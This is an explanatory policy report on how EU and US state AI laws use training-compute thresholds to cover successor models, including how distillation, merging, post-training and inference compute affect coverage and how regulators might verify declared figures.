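# How AI Laws Can Keep Binding New Versions of a Model

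## How AI rules attach to a model, and what counts as a new version

Since 2023, governments in the European Union and the United States have written laws for the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These laws require developers to assess their models for severe risks and report serious incidents, among other things. Lawmakers have mostly attached these duties to models that meet certain criteria, such as taking more than a set amount of computation to train or being able to do certain dangerous things. But developers replace their models within months, and a legislature may need years to pass or amend a statute, so it matters whether a duty that applied to one version of a model still applies to the next.

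A *successor model* is a later release that replaces or builds on an earlier one. It may be a newly trained model, the old model with further training, a smaller model derived from the old one, or the old model repackaged.

### The pace of releases

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public table of current and withdrawn models, lists twelve new Claude models for general use in 2026, plus four in the restricted Mythos line. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the first of the twelve, Claude Opus 4.6, to February 5 and the eleventh, Claude Haiku 5.5, to October 7. The deprecations table suggests November 9 for the twelfth, Claude Fable 5.2. That is about one new model every 25 days. The Opus line alone went through five versions between February and late September.

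OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers shows a similar pace. From January to November 5, 2026, OpenAI released fifteen separately named models in its main GPT line under six new version numbers, from 5.3 to 6.1, not counting variants for coding, voice, images, biology and security. GPT-5.5 reached paying users seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, took the short gap as a sign that models now change through continuous, incremental updates. Google moved its mid-sized Gemini Flash model from version 3.5 to 3.8 between May 19 and September 2, releasing each version in between.

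Developers retire old versions almost as fast as they release new ones. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November 2025 and shut it down less than four months later, in March 2026. Anthropic promises customers only 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A rule that named a particular version would often have nothing left to regulate within a year or so.

These counts depend on how one defines a model. OpenAI sells "Pro" variants of several releases under their own names, and at least one earlier Pro variant was the same model given more time to answer. What developers do to a model between releases helps explain why the count is uncertain.

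### How developers make and change a model

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The developer sets the weights through *pre-training*, in which the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is off. The total computation used in training is the model's *training compute*, which engineers and lawmakers measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

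*Post-training* adjusts the same weights further. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A developer can post-train one base model many times and release the result of each round as a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI released everything from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 without a full new pre-training run. A higher version number is therefore poor evidence of a new base model.

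An unchanged name is equally poor evidence that the weights have stayed the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company trained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to recognize users in distress more accurately, and released the result under the same name. A few months earlier, it had replaced o4-mini with a new snapshot, then withdrew the snapshot in less than a week because its monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content. Most users would have seen the same product name throughout.

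*Distillation* produces a separate model. The developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of a strong model, and the new model inherits much of the strong one's ability. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a voice model released in July 2026, was made this way. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, lists other shortcuts to a similar end, including quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) and pruning (deleting weights that contribute little). *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging each pair or group of corresponding weights. This produces a new set of weights with almost no computation compared with a training run.

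The techniques described so far all produce new or altered weights, but developers also often change what a model does without changing its weights. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also made its coding agent Codex faster at operating a computer by updating its harness, the software through which the model uses tools and carries out long tasks. Safeguards can also change a product's behavior without changing a model's weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it added a mechanism that passes queries on some sensitive topics to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so the product sold as Fable 5 includes both models.

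The other way to change behavior alone is to vary *inference compute*, the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI cut the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking twice in early 2026. It also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake, then reversed that change. OpenAI's o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 but had more thinking time, and expert reviewers preferred its answers in every category tested. For o3-pro's safety information, OpenAI referred readers to the existing o3 document, reasoning that the same weights didn't need a new one even though the product performed better.

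A company can also put a new model behind an existing name. OpenAI offers developers "chat-latest", a name for whatever model currently runs in ChatGPT, and pointed it to a new snapshot on five dates between May and October 2026. Similarly, when Google retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it sent requests under the old name to version 3.1. Weights, behavior and name can each change while the other two stay the same, so a legal definition of "new version" that relies on only one of them will miss some changes.

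### The five parts of a rule

Any rule about AI models has five parts, and each affects what happens when a new version is released. One reporting provision in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 is a short example with all five. It required companies to report to the federal government on what it called dual-use foundation models. The table follows the description of the order's interim test in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI.

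| Part | What it settles | In Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which fact brings a model, system or company under the rule | Training on more than 10^26 operations, with a lower figure for models of biological sequences |
| Object | What the rule binds | The model, through the company developing it |
| Duty | What the company must do | Report to the government |
| Start and end | When the duty begins and stops | Began once a company was "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model; ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
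| Amendment | Who may change the rule | The Department of Commerce, under instructions to update the technical conditions regularly |

Whether a rule applies to a model, a system or a company matters most when a developer releases a successor. A model, in the strict sense, is the weights. A system is the product around them, including the prompt, tools and safeguards, so changing any of these changes the system but not the model. A company continues from one release to the next, so a duty on the company, such as keeping a safety framework (a published account of how the developer assesses and limits severe risks), can carry over to the next model without anyone having to decide whether that model is new. But a duty to test each new model before release requires someone to decide first what counts as a new model.

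The trigger determines how much a developer can know in advance about whether a rule applies. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but can generally measure a model's capabilities only after training it. A rule meant to govern the training itself is therefore hard to base on capabilities.

A legislature can let an agency amend one part of a law's definition and reserve another part for itself. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have done this. Its final text covered models that passed both a compute threshold and a cost floor of $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold by regulation, but changing the cost floor would have required a new statute. Regulation is faster than legislation but still slow. Under federal law, an agency must usually publish a proposed change, take comments and respond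 to them, which according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* takes from several months to several years. White House review of significant rules typically adds several months. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release a dozen models during a fairly quick rulemaking.

### The main laws

The EU AI Act has two regimes. The first covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It places stricter duties on models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training compute exceeds a set level. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers under them a year later. The second regime covers high-risk AI systems, meaning products for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring, which must meet certain requirements before they go on the market. Most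 of those requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

In the United States, the binding laws come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to be open about severe risks. It defines frontier models by a higher compute threshold than the EU's and applies its strictest rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in March 2026 to follow California's wording, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, uses the same definition of a frontier model, and adds annual independent audits from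 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Maldonado describes a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would write a matching definition into federal law.

### Obsolescence and re-versioning

A rule can stop working well for successor models in two ways. One is *obsolescence*, where the rule covers too much or too little because the technology has changed since the text was written. This happened to US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and for several years the controls achieved little.

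A fixed compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. As budgets grow, ordinary models cross it, while better training methods and distillation let very capable models stay under it. How much the excess coverage matters depends on the rule's purpose. Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops that two Washington research centers held in 2023, distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI": models at or beyond the current cutting edge, and any model above a certain level of risk. If lawmakers want to watch the least understood models, a threshold that covers three-year-old technology has failed. If they are worried about a particular danger, covering an old model above the threshold is not a mistake, because the model may be just as dangerous as when it was released.

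*Evasion by re-versioning* is building, naming or timing a release so that a duty attached to an earlier or larger model does not apply. A developer might distill a covered model into one that falls below the threshold, ship a substantial change under an existing name, or release a model shortly before a law takes effect. New York's original RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that language.

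Whether developers would go to such lengths is partly a guess. Toner and Fist argue that attaching strict rules to compute would give developers a strong incentive to account for it creatively. They compare the American requirement that banks report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. Their argument is an analogy made before any of the current laws existed, and they cite no AI developer that has done this. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reports the opposing view that training compute is difficult to manipulate. Both views can be right, because a developer would struggle to hide a training run that fills a data center for months but has much more freedom in deciding which of its many runs belong to which model.

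It is hard to prove that a developer released a model to avoid a legal duty. Developers distill models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they keep old names because customers dislike rewriting their software. A release made for those reasons can look exactly like one made to avoid a duty, and both fall outside the rule. Lawmakers who want a duty to apply to the next release would do better to check whether their wording covers it than to try to prove the developer's motive.

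## Counting training compute when one model is built from another

The compute thresholds in the EU and US state laws are fairly simple to apply to a model trained from scratch in one run. They are harder to apply to a successor, because someone has to decide how much of the computation spent on earlier models counts toward the new one. The EU and the states have different rules for this, but under both, the computation used to train a "teacher" model generally doesn't count toward a distilled model that learned from its outputs.

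### Why lawmakers count computation

Training compute depends mainly on a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, and models generally improve as both increase. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study outside experts wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows that among 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. The study also notes that compute is a poor guide to performance on a particular task, and that a modest amount of post-training can add a lot of ability. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only about a fifth of its R1 model's compute for post-training but got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning.

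Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before release, largely for practical reasons. Developers reserve chips for a big training run in advance, so they can estimate the total compute before they start. Cloud companies can potentially check the figure without seeing how the model works. A high threshold also leaves out small companies, because few of them can afford to reach it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, cite an estimate of around $100 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The California legislature wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

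### The thresholds and the duty to notify

| Training compute | Where | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | EU | The model is probably a general-purpose AI model, if it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| More than 10^26 operations | California, New York, Illinois | A foundation model is a frontier model |

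The lowest figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the AI Act itself. The guidelines explain how the Commission will apply the Act but do not bind providers or courts. The figure is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model.

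The 10^25 threshold is in the Act and has firmer consequences. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins, so the notice may be due months before the model is finished. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

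A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute for as long as it develops the model. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later gives it another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The European Commission would count both, so the updated model's total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold. A provider might dispute this because the recital explaining cumulative compute refers to activities "prior to deployment". Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

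### Two ways to estimate the total

The guidelines offer two formulas. The first works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and D is the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, in the training data. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. The formula suits standard "dense" large language models, which use all their parameters for every token.

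One of the European Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the 10^23 threshold. Another example has only 600 million parameters but is over the threshold, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The second formula works from the hardware:

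C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieved. The Commission applies the formula to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds, to train. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and utilisation of 50%, the total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the threshold.

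Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. By the same formula, a cluster of that size at 50% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 in a little under five months.

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and recommended that providers report both results and use the geometric mean. The Commission instead lets each provider choose its method. The provider must document its assumptions and give an estimate that, in its best judgement, is off by no more than 30% of the reported figure.

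### What a successor inherits under the EU rules

To decide whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, a provider should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The European Commission thinks training methods change too quickly for a complete list of what counts, but its guidelines settle the most common cases.

| Computation behind the new model | Does it count? |
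|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training of the model's own weights | Yes |
| Earlier training of any weights it starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning | No |
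| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Weights bring their training history with them. A developer that takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning has a model at 1.1 × 10^25, however it names the release. This covers the commonest kind of successor, a base model with another round of post-training. Each of OpenAI's releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, for instance, would start from the compute of its base model and add to it. (When a different company makes the changes, a separate test based on a third of the original compute decides whether that company becomes a provider.)

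When a provider merges models, it also adds up their training compute, so two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each count as one model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This total may overstate how capable the merged model is, because it is usually not twice as capable as its parts. Erben and colleagues suggest that when the merged models share a base, the provider should count the base only once. The guidelines don't address that case.

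Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, since it needed them all to find the ten. Generating data can take far more computation than training on it. When Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by having it play Go against itself, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning step would have missed nearly all the computation.

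The guidelines exempt public synthetic data because a provider often can't tell it apart from other text on the internet. But as the guidelines are worded, a developer could publish a dataset it had generated, train on it, and not count the compute used to generate it. Publishing the dataset would also give it to competitors, which should make this unattractive for the most valuable material.

The Commission gives no detailed reason for excluding a teacher model's training compute in distillation, but Erben and colleagues explain why counting it is difficult. Nobody knows how to work out what share of a teacher's training ended up in the student. A developer may also distill from several models owned by other companies, which may never have disclosed their training compute. UltraFeedback, a public dataset used in post-training, drew on 17 models.

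### A distilled model just below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by the first formula, which is above every threshold in the table.

The developer uses the teacher to generate one trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because the teacher's weights don't change, so this step uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including all of the teacher's text, which takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

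The student's cumulative compute is therefore 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the EU does not presume that it poses systemic risk. The teacher's own training doesn't count, although it used 15 times as much compute as this total. But if the developer had generated more than two trillion tokens to keep the best trillion, the compute used for the discarded samples would have pushed the total past 10^25 FLOP.

The permitted 30% error adds to the uncertainty. If the true figure is 30% higher than the reported 8 × 10^24, it is 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, yet the provider's estimate would still have met the Commission's standard for accuracy. The margin doesn't raise the threshold, so a provider that discovered the true figure would have to notify the Commission. But any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 could meet the standard and still belong to a model that is over the threshold.

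The Commission can also place a model under the EU's stricter regime because of its capabilities or impact, rather than its training compute, and it could do so for this student. It would have to make a decision about that particular model, whereas the compute threshold applies automatically.

### How California counts

SB 53's rule is shorter. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the 10^26-operation threshold includes compute from the first training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore can't keep a model out of the law by stopping pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations and doing the rest as post-training. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) makes the same point about New York's nearly identical text.

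The definition does not mention synthetic data, merging or an acceptable margin of error. It doesn't mention distillation either, so it is unclear whether distillation counts as one of the "other material modifications".

In ordinary distillation, the teacher's training compute probably does not count toward the student's total. The student has its own weights and the teacher is left unchanged, so the developer has used a preceding model without modifying it. But suppose the student begins as a copy of the teacher. For example, a developer might prune the teacher's weights and then train what remains on the original's outputs. This does modify a preceding foundation model, so the original training run should count.

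A regulator could argue that the total is not limited to the listed items, because the statute provides that it "shall include" them. The computation used to write the student's training text is a plausible addition, but in the example it would add only 2 × 10^24 operations. It is much harder to argue that a developer trained the student using the computing power that had earlier trained the teacher. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that it may then need to pass another law. This suggests that it knew the definition would leave out some dangerous models.

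The student in the example was trained with less than a tenth of the compute that California requires for a frontier model. Its developer would not have to publish a transparency report for it or report a serious incident involving it, since the text in AGORA only encourages incident reports about foundation models that are not frontier models. The developer would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, and it would keep its duties for that model.

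The definition of a frontier developer is also unclear when the original model came from someone else. Suppose a company takes another developer's model, trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and adds 10^25 of its own, making it a frontier model. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company has used only a tenth of that amount. The definition could be read to count the inherited compute for the company as well as for the model. Otherwise, a frontier model could exist without its latest developer being a frontier developer. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them.

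### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models explicitly. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or one distilled from a frontier model, whatever its own training compute. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the second criterion applied when the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

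In the example, if 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, the teacher cost about $120 million and the student's own training about $6 million, so both would have been frontier models in New York. A developer could still have avoided the clause by distilling more cheaply, which would have become easier as computing prices fell. But the clause reflected the fact that a student's abilities can come from computation spent on another model.

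When Hochul signed the bill, she had already agreed with legislators to change it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Pozza, Scott and White report that the amendment was introduced on January 6, 2026 and finally passed the legislature on March 11. Hochul signed it on March 27. The text published by the New York State Senate repeals the entire first version and replaces it with one that follows California's counting rule almost word for word, without the distillation clause or the $100 million cost requirement.

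Hochul objected that the bill as a whole was vague, and the remedy was to align it with California's law, which had no distillation clause. The clause may therefore have been deleted only to make the two laws match. Its deletion still weakens the argument that the current wording covers distillation, because a New York court could reasonably ask why the legislature wrote a separate clause for distilled models, and then deleted it, if the general rule already covered them.

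### Proposals for closing the gap

Pistillo and Villalobos studied techniques that let developers reach a given level of ability with less training compute. They wrote before the EU guidelines and SB 53 existed, and the US rule they examined, Executive Order 14110, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and California have since decided to count it.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a narrower count, which would include fine-tuning only if it adds up to more than 15% of a model's original training compute, so that regulators would not have to track thousands of minor adaptations. They derived the threshold from earlier research on how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows. The error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so reducing it by 2%, the smallest change they considered statistically reliable, requires about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15)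 ≈ 1.144), which they rounded up to 15%.

The calculation describes general training and gives little information about reinforcement learning aimed at a particular skill. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 1% or less of the original compute. A 15% allowance would leave out many of the most important updates, so the EU and California were probably right not to adopt one. Counting every operation does not solve the problem either, because a small but important update barely changes the total.

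They also estimate that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. Under the EU rules, the compute used to train the original model counts toward the expanded model's total, so expansion helps a developer only if that total stays below the threshold.

Distillation is the more serious loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can reduce the necessary compute by up to about ten times, but their evidence varies widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 2.5 times less compute. Another model, MiniMA, used 50 times less compute than the model it learned from. Several of the examples are small or date from before ChatGPT, and some compare model size instead of training compute, so the tenfold figure is best treated as a rough upper estimate for planning.

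Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could deliberately avoid a training-compute threshold by training a teacher model above it, never releasing that model, and selling only a distilled student that falls below it. Whether this would work depends partly on how regulators treat models that stay inside a company. Pistillo and Villalobos give no example of a developer doing this.

One of the two proposed remedies is to regulate any student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold. This resembles New York's original clause without the $5 million minimum and would cover the student in the example. It works well when one company owns both models. A company that trains a model on a competitor's outputs may not know the teacher's training compute, although a regulator could solve much of this problem by publishing a list of models above the threshold.

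The other remedy is to adjust the count for the compute that distillation saves. Applying the full factor of ten would raise the student's count from 8 × 10^24 FLOP to 8 × 10^25, far above the EU threshold. But it would also put every distilled model above 10^24 FLOP over the threshold, including many that gained much less than tenfold from their teachers. The first remedy fits the problem better because it depends on a fact about the teacher rather than an uncertain estimate of the saving.

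The case for leaving distilled models out is that a student usually doesn't surpass its teacher, so if the teacher is already under the stricter rules, regulators should have a fair idea of the worst the student can do. This is a reasonable argument for a lighter set of tests, but it doesn't justify dropping incident reports, because a small, cheap model may reach many more users than its teacher did.

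### Checking the declared figure

All these rules rely on numbers that developers calculate themselves. Erben and colleagues considered how a regulator could check these numbers and find undeclared training runs.

For declared runs, the easiest check is to compare estimates. A regulator can ask for the design-based and hardware-based figures and make a third estimate from the electricity used in training. The AI Act already lets the Commission request the necessary documents. But estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues treat a gap as evidence of a violation only when it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. A developer that invented a consistent set of figures could pass this check.

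Cloud companies could provide independent evidence, because they already record how many chips a customer used and for how long. Their records would usually give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. A determined developer could split its work among several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centers or have close ties to the company that owns them. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help or the companies' voluntary cooperation to get the records.

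To find undeclared runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must. They could also keep a register of big computing clusters, using company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. Protected whistleblowers could help with both problems. Researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology isn't ready. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification probably isn't feasible without new laws or international agreements.

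They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A distilled model would stand out this way even if its developer had reported every operation correctly. The check could therefore help regulators find distilled models to examine more closely, but it would not prove that anyone had broken the rules.

None of these methods is precise enough for a model close to the threshold. The student, with a declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed it if the true figure were 1.3 times as high, and two honest estimates of the same training run often differ by more than that. Verification is better suited to finding a large hidden run, such as the one that produced the teacher. But proving how much compute the teacher used would not bring the student under the rules, because neither the EU nor California adds a separate teacher's training compute to the student's total.

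## How fixed compute thresholds age and how they are updated

Providers compare a model's total training compute with a threshold, which is fixed in current laws. As training budgets grow, ordinary models cross the threshold, and as training methods improve, capable models increasingly fall below it. No single number solves both problems, because raising the threshold to exempt ordinary models would miss even more of the capable ones, and lowering it to cover capable models would include even more of the ordinary ones.

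### Growth in the number of covered models

Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps public databases on how companies train AI. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010, with a few models near the top and many far below. Combining this distribution with the expected number of new models gives an estimate of how many will exceed any given threshold.

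| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows at an accelerating rate because models cluster in size. When the largest training run is only slightly above the threshold, few others exceed it. As the largest runs grow, by 4.6 times a year in the median scenario, the threshold falls within the range of compute that many companies use.

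These figures count new training runs, not releases. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. A law that treats each release as a separate model would cover many more. But the totals are cumulative, and developers will have withdrawn many earlier models by 2030, so a regulator would have fewer than 235 to watch.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it reached this stage sooner. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 included the best models of the time, but also Inflection-2 and Mistral Large, which newer models had long since overtaken. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months. Stan (2026) reports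 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people. That is too few to examine every covered model closely, so the unit will have to choose which ones to focus on.

The growing number of covered models matters less in California because SB 53's strictest duties fall only on companies with high revenue, and each can use one safety framework for all its models. Another covered model from the same company requires another transparency report, but it doesn't give the state another company to supervise.

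### Capable models that stay below the threshold

Better training methods lower the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in January 2026 could be matched with 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. By then, the kind of model California wanted to cover would be below even the EU's threshold. Researchers disagree about the real rate, but any steady improvement would eventually bring equally capable models below a fixed threshold.

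In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that lowering the threshold on a schedule probably won't be enough, because developers have also changed what they use compute for. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably produced a better model. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason through problems now adds much more ability per operation than pre-training does.

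OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, probably started from GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. With that training and more computing time per answer, o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%. On hard competition mathematics, the score rose from 50% to 95%. If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, adding a tenth brings the total to about 4.2 × 10^25, so a regulator looking only at that total would see a minor update.

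### A successor trained with less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-documented case of a model that probably took less training compute than its predecessor. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the reversal with hypothetical costs. OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance.

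OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, post-training data and time, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model. Epoch's account is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not published the compute figures. It also covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted.

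After the drop, GPT-5 was probably still above the EU's threshold, but it could have been on either side of California's. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but it inferred that figure from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI's usual hundredfold increase per generation suggests a roughly tenfold increase over GPT-4 for half a generation, which would put GPT-4.5 near 2 × 10^26. Both figures are above the EU's threshold, but only the second is above California's.

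Epoch AI also found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. It estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of those models would have used less than about 6.3 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, California's threshold was higher than the compute used for most of the world's best models when the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. A threshold can therefore be too high at the start, as well as too low later.

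### More computation at the time of use

A developer or user can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each one. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites research suggesting that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute three- to tenfold. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. Its training compute would still be far below every threshold for the strictest duties, and its weights would be unchanged, but it would perform like a model far above those thresholds.

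Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and raising that limit takes further research. The gains are largest on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Someone also has to pay for the extra computation every time, so few people could use a small model this way on a large scale.

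For severe misuse, though, a few good answers might be enough. Ord's example is someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who needs high performance on only a handful of tasks. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI at the time of use, finds that no existing compute threshold attaches a duty to inference. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how providers can meet their duties, does require them to consider inference compute when they assess a model's risks. But this requirement covers only models already under the stricter rules, and a smaller model with a large inference budget does not come under those rules automatically.

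Ord suggests that the main threshold could stay at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, with a lower one of about 10^24 for models trained to make good use of long thinking. He acknowledges that this would blur the clear boundary that makes compute thresholds useful. Reasoning training is now common, so the lower threshold might also end up applying to nearly everyone.

### Whether compute still works as a first filter

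Defenders of compute thresholds need compute only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not to predict exactly what a model can do. The figure is available before training and, as the article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's team points out, means the same thing at every company. Ord adds that large models also benefit from longer thinking, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

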